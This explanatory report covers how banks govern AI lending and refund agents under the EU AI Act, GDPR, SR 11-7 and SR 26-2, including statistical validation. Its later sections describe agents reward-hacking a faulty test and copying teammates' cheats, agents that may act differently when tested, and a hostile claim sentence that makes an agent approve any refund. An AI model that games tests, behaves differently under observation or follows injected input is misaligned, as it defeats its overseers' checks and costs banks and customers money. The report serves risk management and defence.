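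Under the amended AI Act, the text of which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a bank that deploys a lending agent will have to follow the supplier's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to carry it out. It must keep the agent's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the agent. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and inform the supplier and the authorities. Banks can meet the Act's general duty to monitor the agent by following existing EU rules on internal governance.

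Before first use, the bank must also assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights and report the results to the authorities. The assessment describes who the agent is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and how the bank will handle complaints.

Counsel should check early whether the company is only a deployer or also the system's provider, because providers have heavier duties on design, testing and documentation. A bank that builds its own lending agent on another company's model will probably be both. An agent approved today may still be running in December 2027, so the approval should name someone to make it compliant by then.

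### What personal data the agent may use

Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for or a compatible one, and only as far as that purpose requires. Suppose the bank wants its refund agent to keep notes on past disputes and share them with a marketing agent that chooses which customers to offer loans. Customers supplied those details to recover money, so the bank would need a separate legal justification to use them for marketing. The privacy team can approve the refund agent on condition that the marketing agent has no access to the notes and that the bank deletes them on a fixed schedule.

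Under the GDPR, a company must assess the privacy impact of any processing likely to put people at high risk before starting it. If the company can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead, so an executive can't simply accept the risk. In other cases, management may reject the advice of the data protection officer, whom many companies must appoint. This officer can't have duties that create a conflict of interest, which is a good reason not to make them the agent's approver.

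### Supplier contracts and insurance

An injured customer will usually claim against the company that deployed the agent. The supplier contract determines how much the company can recover from the supplier. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of $300,000, and a faulty update makes the refund agent pay out its daily maximum of $1 million, the bank could lose at least $700,000. Counsel should report that potential loss to whoever accepts the risk.

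Counsel should also look for advance notice of model changes, access to logs, help with investigations, and limits on training with the company's data. Some terms are compulsory. When a supplier processes personal data for a company, the GDPR requires a contract that limits the supplier to the company's documented instructions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks' technology contracts to include termination rights, and audit rights where the service supports a critical function. A lawyer can block an agent by refusing to sign a contract that lacks these terms.

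Insurance cover depends on the wording of each policy. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A cyber policy might cover losses from a hacker breaking into the payment system but not from a fraudster persuading an authorised agent to issue credits. Before launch, the bank should ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether it covers the second case.

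### The directors' duty to oversee

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have set the leading standard for board oversight since the *Caremark* case (1996). Directors breach their duty if, in bad faith, they make no effort to set up a system for reporting major risks, or set one up and ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a deadly listeria outbreak, because they had alleged facts suggesting that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. In 2023, a lower Delaware court extended the oversight duty to executives within their own areas.

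Shareholders rarely win these cases, and a business loss alone, such as money a bank loses on wrong refunds, isn't enough. The case looks more like Blue Bell if the bank's lending agent unlawfully refuses applicants for a year and the board has never asked for reports on credit decisions.

The most useful record shows what the board learned and what it did in response. For a high-risk agent, the file should contain the proposal, each reviewer's objection and how the company resolved it, the conditions, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. The minutes should show that directors received regular reports and followed up on problems. Since March 2025, Delaware law has mostly limited shareholders' inspection of company documents to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so a careful discussion missing from the minutes may be hard to prove. A written warning with no response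 can also hurt directors, because it is evidence that they ignored it. Lawyers should put their advice in a separate document, because copying a lawyer on a business record doesn't make it confidential in court.

### Three assessments of one agent

Legal, privacy and compliance teams often read the same proposal with different questions in mind.

| Function | Main question about the lending agent | What it can typically block |
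|---|---|---|
| Legal | Do the law and the company's contracts allow this, and who is liable? | An unlawful use, or a contract on unacceptable terms |
| Privacy | May the bank use this information about these people for this purpose? | Access to personal data |
| Compliance | Will daily practice meet the regulations and the bank's own rules? | A launch without the required notices, training or monitoring |

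When each team runs its own assessment, the owner answers the same questions three times and may get incompatible instructions. Compliance might want full logs kept for seven years to defend credit decisions, while privacy wants them deleted after six months. Legal might rate the agent high-risk because the AI Act does, while privacy rates it medium-risk because the bank already holds the data. Such uncoordinated criteria contributed to FinCo's six-month waits. Separate reviews can also leave gaps, for example if legal and privacy each assume the other has checked whether the supplier trains on customer data.

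The teams can share one description of the agent and still reach separate conclusions. If any team finds a use unlawful, that finding should stand even if the other teams rate the use favourably. One named executive should settle conflicts such as how long to keep logs. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a privacy assessment in the fundamental rights assessment. But a privacy assessment may barely cover how a refused applicant can complain, so the bank would still have to add this.

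## What SR 11-7 asked of banks, and how it applies to an agent

US bank supervisors rescinded SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, and its replacement, SR 26-2, does not cover generative or agentic AI. The old guidance is still a useful template because it describes in detail how a bank can decide whether to rely on a system that might be wrong. Banks also spent heavily on validation cycles, documentation and departments to comply with it, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so many will probably use the same staff and forms to review agents.

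### Models, errors and misuse

SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. For example, a credit-scoring model calculates an applicant's probability of default from their income and payment history and reports it to a loan officer. The inputs can be qualitative or based on expert judgement, provided the output is quantitative.

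Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Errors can enter anywhere from the model's design to its code. Even a sound model can be dangerous if misused, as when a bank applies a score built from data on salaried borrowers to self-employed ones.

The main safeguard is effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need the incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them and the influence to have them fixed.

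Most of this challenge takes place in validation, which has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: reviewers examine the model's design, theory, data and assumptions, and the evidence for them.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check that the model still works as intended when products, customers or markets change.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare the model's outputs with what actually happened, such as predicted and actual defaults.

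Before first using a model, a bank had to validate it in as much depth as its risk warranted. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank had to keep the model out of use or restrict it very tightly. It also had to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes.

SR 11-7 asked banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired, listing each one's purpose, restrictions, inputs, responsible people and validation dates. The board was ultimately responsible for keeping model risk within the bank's tolerance. Each model's owner was accountable for its use and performance. Control staff managed the independent validation. They could restrict a model's use, or allow temporary use before validation was complete, subject to deadlines and limits. Internal audit tested whether model risk management was effective overall, without repeating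 the validation.

### Guidance that was legally a rule

The Federal Reserve maintained that SR 11-7 was not binding. In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and the Federal Reserve had never submitted SR 11-7. GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule because it set future policy and substantially affected how banks operated.

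The Act's definition of a rule is broad enough to include guidance, so the finding doesn't mean that banks had been legally obliged to follow SR 11-7, which GAO still described as non-binding. The finding mainly affected Congress. Brannon and Carey (2024) explain in *The Congressional Review Act* that Congress has treated such opinions as a substitute for the missing submission, which lets it vote to overturn the agency's action. It first did so in 2018, with a different document. The agencies eventually withdrew SR 11-7 themselves.

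### Whether an agent is a model

An agent arguably meets the literal definition of a model, because its language model uses statistics to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text, and those probabilities are quantitative estimates. But the bank uses the resulting credit, file note and email to the customer, not the probabilities. Even when the refund agent proposes an $80 credit, it has usually copied the amount from the claim rather than estimated it.

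Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that model risk management is the right frame for agents, because agents are models whose outputs drive consequential decisions. But they note a difference from credit models. A credit model produces a number that a person or another system then uses, so there is usually time to catch a mistake, while an agent's output can take effect at once. They would therefore measure the consequences of an agent's actions, especially how far the harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it, rather than the size of its errors.

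Most agents probably fall outside SR 11-7's definition of a model, though some of their parts fall inside it. If the refund agent uses a score for the likelihood of fraud, the score counts as a model but the tool that pays the customer doesn't. A bank that followed the definition strictly would validate the score and overlook the payments.

In a footnote to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that qualitative approaches outside the definition of a model "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". So whether an agent counted as a model could affect which department reviewed it, but was never a good reason to skip the review.

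### Which parts carry over

Nagaraj and Lee find that the governance side of model risk management transfers to agents almost intact, but the methods of measuring and absorbing losses do not. The table similarly shows how far each part of SR 11-7 transfers to agents.

| Part of SR 11-7 | What it becomes for an agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of agents with their tools and permissions | Yes |
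| Board, owner, control staff and audit | The same roles | Yes |
| Error and misuse | The same two, plus deliberate attack | With changes |
| Effective challenge | Challenge by people who also understand security and the work itself | With changes |
| Conceptual soundness | A review of the system built around a closed model | With changes |
| Ongoing monitoring | Monitoring of actions, supplier updates and human approvals | With changes |
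| Outcomes analysis | Checks on the agent's steps and on what it changed | Partly; it fails against attackers |
| Extra capital against model error | Money set aside for wrong payments | Only for harm that money can repair |

Under SR 11-7, any variation of a model that warranted its own validation was a separate inventory entry, cross-referenced to the others. This rule is especially useful for agents. If a bank runs ten agents on the same language model, it should list all ten and record what they share.

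The clearest failure is in the last row. Banks could hold extra capital against losses from a faulty model, and they can do the same for refunds an agent issues by mistake, but capital can't recover customer records that an agent has emailed to a stranger.

### Challenging an agent effectively

The Federal Reserve and OCC warned against relying on a model's users to challenge it, because users are less likely to question results that favour them. For example, the head of card disputes might be delighted with a refund agent that clears the backlog and draws few complaints, even though an agent that credits almost everyone would produce the same results.

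The reviewers need more varied skills than before. A statistician who can find the flaw in a credit score may not know how a sentence in a customer's claim could trigger a payment, and a security specialist who sees that risk may not recognise a wrong decision about a disputed hotel deposit. The bank therefore needs both on the team, along with someone who has settled disputes. The reviewers should be able to run the agent themselves in a copy of the live systems, because a demonstration by the developers will mostly show cases that work.

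Influence is easier to check. Under SR 11-7, a bank could show it with cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. The same evidence works for agents. If a validation team has reviewed 60 agents and never removed a permission, added a limit or delayed a launch, then either the developers are extraordinarily careful or the team has no influence.

### Conceptual soundness when the model is closed

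A validator can read the formula behind a credit score and ask why each variable is in it. A bank that uses a vendor's language model usually can't see the model's weights or training data, and seeing them wouldn't give it a readable explanation of how the model settles disputes.

SR 11-7 addressed part of this problem, because banks were already buying models whose workings suppliers kept secret. Banks had to ask the supplier for evidence about the model's design, tests and limitations, and then validate their own use of it. Where they couldn't examine how the model worked, they could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. They also needed a plan in case the supplier withdrew the model. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, likewise accepts benchmarking or measures of interpretability where reviewing the theory is impractical,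 though only for the models it covers.

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the output changes when an input changes. For the refund agent, validators could take 500 past disputes and alter a detail in each that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name or the order of two sentences. If 25 verdicts change, irrelevant details may be affecting the verdict in 5% of cases, or 100 disputes a day. Validators should also run the unaltered disputes twice, because some verdicts might change even when the input doesn't. Then they can alter something that should matter, such as the merchant's proof of delivery, and check whether the verdict changes.

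To benchmark the agent, validators would compare it with experienced employees and with a simple rule-based program. If the program does equally well, the bank has little reason to accept the agent's extra risk. Agreement with another agent is weaker evidence, particularly if both run on the same language model and could share its mistakes.

Validators can still inspect the design of everything around the model. Nagaraj and Lee replace the review of conceptual soundness with a review of the agent's architecture and containment. For the refund agent, validators would ask why a language model has to read the claim, which steps ordinary software could do, and which limits would hold if the model's output were completely wrong. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does. Good results on tested disputes are therefore weak evidence of how the agent will handle unfamiliar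 ones, which is a reason to limit it to the kinds of disputes it was tested on.

### Reliability profiles

Before validators can test an agent, they need to know exactly what the bank says it can do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for that claim. Hsu formerly led the OCC as Acting Comptroller, and three of the paper's contributors work at MLCommons, a non-profit that sponsors the profile.

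A profile covers one deployed agent, including its model version, tools, credentials and owner. It describes the agent on four scales or lists:

- Autonomy, from T0 (the agent can't act) to T4 (it acts without approval at the time).
- The setting in which it works, such as the task, customers and country.
- The actions it may and may not take, chosen from twelve classes that run from reading data to creating other agents.
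- The controls around it, from a catalogue of 55.

For the refund agent, the claim might be that it works reliably on card disputes of up to $500 when an employee approves each credit. The permitted actions would be those listed on the agent's card, and the prohibited ones would include changing permissions and creating other agents. The payment system enforces the $500 cap and the approval requirement. A tester could disprove any part of this claim that was false.

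The same profile can rest on any of three levels of evidence. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without testing the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest of the four, so if outsiders have tested the permissions but the bank has only documented the approval step, the agent is at Level 1. Failing a minimum safety requirement blocks the profile, however good the average results are. Certain changes, such as giving the agent a more consequential type of action, void the profile.

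Hsu and colleagues improve on SR 11-7 in how they treat human approval. Under the old guidance, a high rate of overrides was a sign that a model needed work. With an agent, a very low rate may also be a bad sign, because employees may have stopped reading the proposals they approve. Hsu and colleagues, like IMDA, suggest monitoring approvals. They would also have testers slip in wrong but harmless proposals, block them from taking effect, and count how many the employees catch. If employees are approving proposals without checking them, the agent moves up to the tier that matches its actual autonomy.

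The proposal also addresses the number of agents a bank may have to validate. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, too many for any validation team to follow each agent individually. Under the proposal, such a platform would have its own profile, which would claim a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. If one agent exceeded that ceiling, it would disprove the claim and void every profile that depended on it.

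The proposal is a working draft, so it is supported by reasoning rather than results. It also treats independence differently from SR 11-7. A bank's own validation team, separate from the developers, would have satisfied the old guidance, but under the proposal that team's tests reach only Level 2.

### What counts as an outcome

Outcomes analysis is simplest when a model makes one prediction that the bank can later check against what happened, such as whether a borrower will default. The refund agent takes many steps, and its decision on a claim is only one of its results. It might correctly accept a claim but post the credit twice, or read another customer's file in the process.

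For each test case, validators should therefore record at least whether the verdict was right, whether every step was permitted, and what had changed in the bank's systems by the end. Hsu and colleagues would also measure consistency across repeated runs, attempts at prohibited actions, and whether the agent recognises a case outside its remit. They would report these results separately because a high average could hide a dangerous failure.

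Testing each step separately isn't enough, because small risks add up over a task. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the chance of at least one harmful action in a task as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance at each step and T is the number of steps. If h is 1 in 10,000 and a dispute takes ten steps, the chance is about 0.1% per dispute. At 2,000 disputes a day, that is about two harmful actions a day. The formula assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that steps don't affect each other, but in practice an early mistake can make later ones much more likely.

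The bank never learns the outcome of some claims. A fraudster who receives a credit won't report the error, and a customer with a valid claim may give up after a refusal. If the bank counts only complaints and reversed credits, it will miss both. Experienced employees should decide a random sample of claims again, including refused ones, without seeing the agent's decisions.

### How many clean trials are enough

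Suppose the bank defines a serious error as a credit to the wrong card, a credit above the disputed amount, or an email that discloses another customer's data. If it tests the agent on 3,000 disputes and finds none, the true rate of serious errors could still be above zero.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) uses this formula in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* and notes that 12 trials without an error still allow an error rate of about 22%, and that a 1% bound requires 299 such trials.

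| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors a day at that rate, with 2,000 disputes | Staff time to check the trials, at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 20 | 20 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 200 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2, or one every five days | 2,000 hours |

The bound is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the test results. The true rate may be much lower, but the bank can't claim that on this evidence alone. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 disputes, it needs about 30,000 trials with no serious errors, which would take one employee about a year to check.

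A single error in the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%, or three errors a day. If the developers fix the fault and rerun the same disputes without error, they show that the fix worked on those disputes. The rerun can't support the 0.1% figure, because the developers have adjusted the agent to the test. To support that figure, they need a clean run on 3,000 new disputes.

The trials also have to be independent and representative. If the team writes 30 versions of each of 100 disputes, it may have only 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%, or 60 errors a day. Running the same dispute many times measures how consistent the agent is, but it doesn't add new situations. A sample from a quiet month may contain none of the disputes that follow an airline's collapse.

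### Why hostile inputs break the arithmetic

The calculation treats disputes as random draws from a stable population, but an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a certain sentence makes the autonomous version of the refund agent accept any claim, and none of the 3,000 test disputes contains it. The test finds no errors, and the calculated upper bound is two errors a day. Then fraudsters discover the sentence and share it, and the next day 200 of them each claim $500. The bank loses $100,000 even though the test results were accurate.

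Adding attacks to the test doesn't restore the bound. If 3,000 attempts by hired testers all fail, the result applies only to those testers and their methods. A later attacker may be more skilled or may use a technique that didn't exist during the test. Nagaraj and Lee add that an agent may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a borrower's default history doesn't change in response to testing.

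Attacks also tend to cause several problems at once. One attack can make a harmful action more likely, suppress the logs that would reveal it and open up more systems. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the simulation shows why average losses can mislead but doesn't estimate how much a bank would lose.

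Attack tests are still worth running, because one success proves that a vulnerability exists, but the bank also has to estimate what a successful attack could cost. Nagaraj and Lee recommend reverse stress testing, which starts from a disaster and works back to its causes. For the refund agent to lose $1 million in a day, every dispute would have to end in a $500 credit, the approval step would have to fail, and the losses would have to go unnoticed until evening. A daily cap in the payment system would prevent that loss.

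The paper also proves that detection and rollback can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that no review can intercept the action, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. The assumption doesn't apply if the payment system holds each credit until an alert employee approves it. It does apply to an agent that can email customer records outside the bank without review. In that case, the only reliable remedy is to remove its permission to send them.

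### Agents that pass alone and fail together

SR 11-7 required banks to consider model risk in aggregate, including interactions between models and reliance on common data or assumptions. This requirement matters more with agents. If a bank splits its refund work among 20 regional agents that run on the same language model, a fault in the model can affect all 20 on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding more agents doesn't diversify away this risk.

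de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 automated components that approve credit. They work at Santander's AI laboratory but used no bank data. The simulation had two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, one of which had thinner credit records and therefore less certain scores. Each component passed a local check that applicants with the same score and circumstances got the same decision. But all of them reacted to a shared signal about losses by penalising uncertainty more heavily. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, without a single failed check. When the researchers added a monitor that watched the total gap and restricted the components responsible, it stayed at 5.2 points.

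The simulation shows clearly how a bank can pass every check and still treat a group badly. It is less convincing as evidence that the number of agents was the cause. Every component penalised uncertainty, so comparing approval rates between the groups would probably have exposed the problem in any one of them. The simulation also gave the monitor perfect information about the gap, and it didn't include an estimate of what the monitor's restrictions would cost the business. The practical lesson for banks is to measure outcomes by group, for each agent and for all of them together.

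Agents can also change each other's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only by cheating, which they were instructed not to do. On one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

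Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw the cheats in the record went on to cheat. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one set of teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

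These results undermine validating an agent only in isolation, because the model and the rule stayed the same and only the agents around it changed. They don't show that refund agents would behave this way, because all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule.

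A bank can test for the same effect before approval. If its refund agents will share a log of past decisions, validators can place an improper but accepted credit in the log and see whether other agents copy it. If they do, the bank could give each agent access only to its own cases, or remove improper decisions from the log instead of marking them as rejected.

### Agents as validators

Banks have so many trials to check that they have reason to let agents do some of the validation. Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, which suggests that an AI system can be good at a narrow checking task. Validation is a broader task, and people can easily credit an agent with work that ordinary software has already done.

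Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a way to avoid this. The bank first builds a validation process from fixed tests, without language models. It then adds an agent for one task and credits the agent only with faults that the fixed tests missed. The agent can propose findings but can't waive a test or approve a model.

To test this scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei created six versions of a made-up credit score containing five faults, three of which the fixed tests already reported. Five scripted sets of responses stood in for agents. One repeated the fixed tests' findings, another asked for more evidence in every case, and a third accepted whatever the developers had written. Ordinary scoring gave all four flawed scripts the same result, 3 of 5 faults found. Under the stricter scoring, none of the four had found either of the two remaining faults. All but the script that repeated the tests' findings also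 lost marks for raising false alarms, making unnecessary requests or accepting false statements.

The study tests a scoring method without using a real agent, so it leaves open whether agents make good validators. It does show how easily a test can make a system look better than it is. An earlier version of Ahmadi Achachlouei's evaluation passed all 41 of its checks despite containing five defects, including a comparison that never ran the model it was supposed to examine.

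The agent must also save enough staff time to cover its cost. In one of the paper's examples, an agent costs $100,000 to introduce and $100 per validation, and staff time costs $150 an hour. To break even, the agent must save more than 67 hours per validation if the bank does 10 validations, or 14 hours if it does 50. Time spent checking the agent's work is subtracted from the hours saved.

A validating agent also can't supply effective challenge by itself. It has no standing in the bank, so a person must be able to take its findings to management and insist on a change. Its independence depends on who writes and can change its instructions. If the refund agent's developers configure the validating agent, they are in effect reviewing their own work.

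### Whether the template fits

One argument for extending SR 11-7's approach to agents is that banks already have inventories, trained validators, and control staff with the authority to say no. A bank that set up a separate process for agents would have to build that authority again, probably while business units were pressing for quick approvals. Nagaraj and Lee note that model risk management isn't specific to finance, since it applies wherever an institution relies on a model and bears the consequences of its errors.

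The first argument against applying SR 11-7 to agents is that it was written for models that produce estimates, and its statistical methods do little against an adversary. Its timetable is also slow for agents. An annual review suits a credit score that changes every two years, but a supplier may update an agent's model several times before the review is due. SR 11-7 did, however, require validation after material changes. According to Orrick, industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that banks, especially small ones, were applying the guidance more rigidly than the agencies had intended. Reviewing thousands of minor agents that rigidly would create long queues.

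Hsu and colleagues take a position between the two. They think excluding agents from SR 26-2 gave banks more flexibility but left supervisors' expectations undefined, and they would set those expectations through a new kind of document rather than the old guidance. Yet much of their proposal, including limits on use, independent testing and fresh validation after a material change, has a counterpart in SR 11-7.

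The two sides disagree less about who should challenge an agent than about what that person should examine. The mismatch is most serious when a bank puts an agent through its old process without changing the questions. Internal audit can detect this by reading a few validation reports. If a report gives an accuracy figure but doesn't list what the agent is permitted to do, the bank has validated only the underlying model.

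## What bank supervisors have said since April 2026

SR 26-2 left each US bank to decide how to govern its agents. Less than seven months later, the OCC gave its examiners a guide to reviewing those decisions, but said the guide sets no expectations for banks. State supervisors had published their own guide in September. Supervisors in Britain, Canada and Singapore still include AI in the guidance they expect banks to follow, so an international bank may have to justify the same agent in quite different ways.

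### Which banks and models SR 26-2 covers

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 26-2 jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They generally exclude smaller banks, but the guidance may still be relevant to those that have many complex models or do business unusual for a community bank.

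The OCC (2026) told community banks in its own bulletin that the guidance applies to all of them, subject to these limitations. It also withdrew its handbook's model risk booklet and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, so examiners lost some of their detailed instructions at the same time as banks did.

The new guidance covers fewer systems than SR 11-7 did. It defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. SR 11-7 didn't require complexity, and it also included mathematical theories. The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules that aren't based on one of the listed kinds of theory. The agencies don't say how complex a method has to be, so each bank has to decide for itself.

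Suppose a bank automatically refunds any duplicate charge under $50 and uses a score to estimate whether other claims are fraudulent. The refund rule isn't a model under SR 26-2, but the score probably is. Both can lead to the same credit, and a badly written rule could issue thousands of incorrect credits.

The agencies also define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, where SR 11-7 covered adverse consequences of any kind. When a lending model wrongly refuses an applicant, the bank may lose almost nothing, even though the applicant goes without the loan. Under a narrow reading of the new definition, that harm would count only if it led to something like a fine or a lawsuit. Credit laws still protect the applicant, but a bank that sets its priorities by this definition could give such errors too little attention.

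### Materiality and validation

Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality determines how much oversight it needs. Materiality combines the model's purpose with its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to business decisions. The agencies generally consider models riskier if they help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk.

The bank's fraud score influences up to $1 million of refunds a day and helps manage a financial risk, so it ranks high on both. A score that picks which customers receive a newsletter ranks low on both, so the bank can list it, watch for signs that it is becoming more important, and do little else. If the marketing team starts using it to decide who is offered a loan, the bank has to reconsider.

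The agencies still generally expect banks to validate a model before first using it, but they allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. A bank that uses a model before validating it should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and choose suitable controls. For example, if a new kind of card fraud is spreading, the bank might start using an unvalidated fraud score immediately, but only to send suspicious claims to employees. It could use the score to refuse claims once validators have finished.

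Several firm requirements of SR 11-7 became looser or disappeared.

| Subject | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Temporary, with limits and a deadline | Possible in some circumstances, with controls but no stated deadline |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible for model risk | Absent from the section on roles |
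| Inventory | Banks should keep one, with specified contents | Common industry practice, with contents that vary |
| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence and influence |
| Quality of validation | Depends partly on independence from development and use | Depends on rigour rather than organisational structure |

Supervisors have kept the principle of effective challenge almost unchanged. A bank can now organise validation more freely, but it still needs reviewers who can get a model changed. The lack of a deadline for temporary use is a greater weakness, because temporary use can easily become permanent. A bank can fix this by putting an expiry date on every early approval.

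### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidance

The agencies state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore shouldn't criticise a bank merely for skipping a validation that the guidance describes. But if the unvalidated model causes large losses, the skipped validation could become evidence of an unsound practice.

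The OCC and the FDIC have also made it harder for examiners to criticise banks in general. New standards direct examiners to material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. For the first time, the OCC published its policy on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices that a bank must correct a problem. The OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that wouldn't lead to the same response at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

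These standards could leave many agents with little outside scrutiny. The refund agent's worst daily loss of $1 million is about 0.003% of the assets of a $30 billion bank. An examiner might reasonably decide that this isn't a material financial risk and that a missing approval record is only a documentation problem. The OCC's revised approach also covers compliance with laws and regulations, so it would cover an agent that unlawfully refuses loans.

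The change also affects authority inside the bank. A validator who wanted to delay a launch could once cite SR 11-7 and warn that examiners would object. That argument is now much weaker, and for agents SR 26-2 offers no support. If model risk management is to keep its right to block an agent, the bank has to write that right into its own policy. Otherwise, the head of a business unit can fairly question the validator's authority to refuse.

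### Footnote 3

In a footnote to the definition of a model, the agencies describe generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. They add that a bank's "risk management and governance practices should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

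The footnote splits the refund agent much as SR 11-7's definition did. The guidance covers the fraud score but not the language model, the agent built around it, or the agent's permission to post credits. It also doesn't cover the $500 cap in the payment system, because the cap is a fixed rule.

The exclusion can also encourage banks to choose the wrong technology. The guidance covers a conventional statistical model that estimates an applicant's chance of default, but not a large language model asked for the same estimate, even though validators would find the language model harder to understand. A team in a hurry might choose the language model because the guidance doesn't cover it. The bank can remove this incentive by requiring equally strict validation of any system that produces an estimate for credit decisions.

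Footnote 3 only withdraws an official description of good practice for agents, so a bank has to write its own and be able to defend it. Agents are still subject to the law and to the general requirement to run a bank safely, and a bank can still choose to apply the principles of SR 26-2 to them.

### The OCC's guide for examiners

In May 2026 the OCC published a report on risks to banks, including AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks. The law firm Goodwin's blog post *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took it as a sign that guidance on AI governance was coming. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026) reported that the three agencies also planned to ask the public for information on AI and model risk, which would not by itself give banks any guidance.

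On November 4, 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' AI. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order. It notes that the model risk principles in its April guidance apply to other kinds of AI, which makes the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The framework therefore addresses the gap left by footnote 3, but only for the OCC's own examiners, who don't supervise state-chartered banks. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

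The OCC groups sixteen components into six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The illustrative questions in the last column below are not from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it handle a disputed loan payment, or only card charges? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What is the most it could pay out before someone noticed? |
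| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Which system blocks a credit that nobody has approved? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting | Who learns that employees have stopped rejecting its proposals? |
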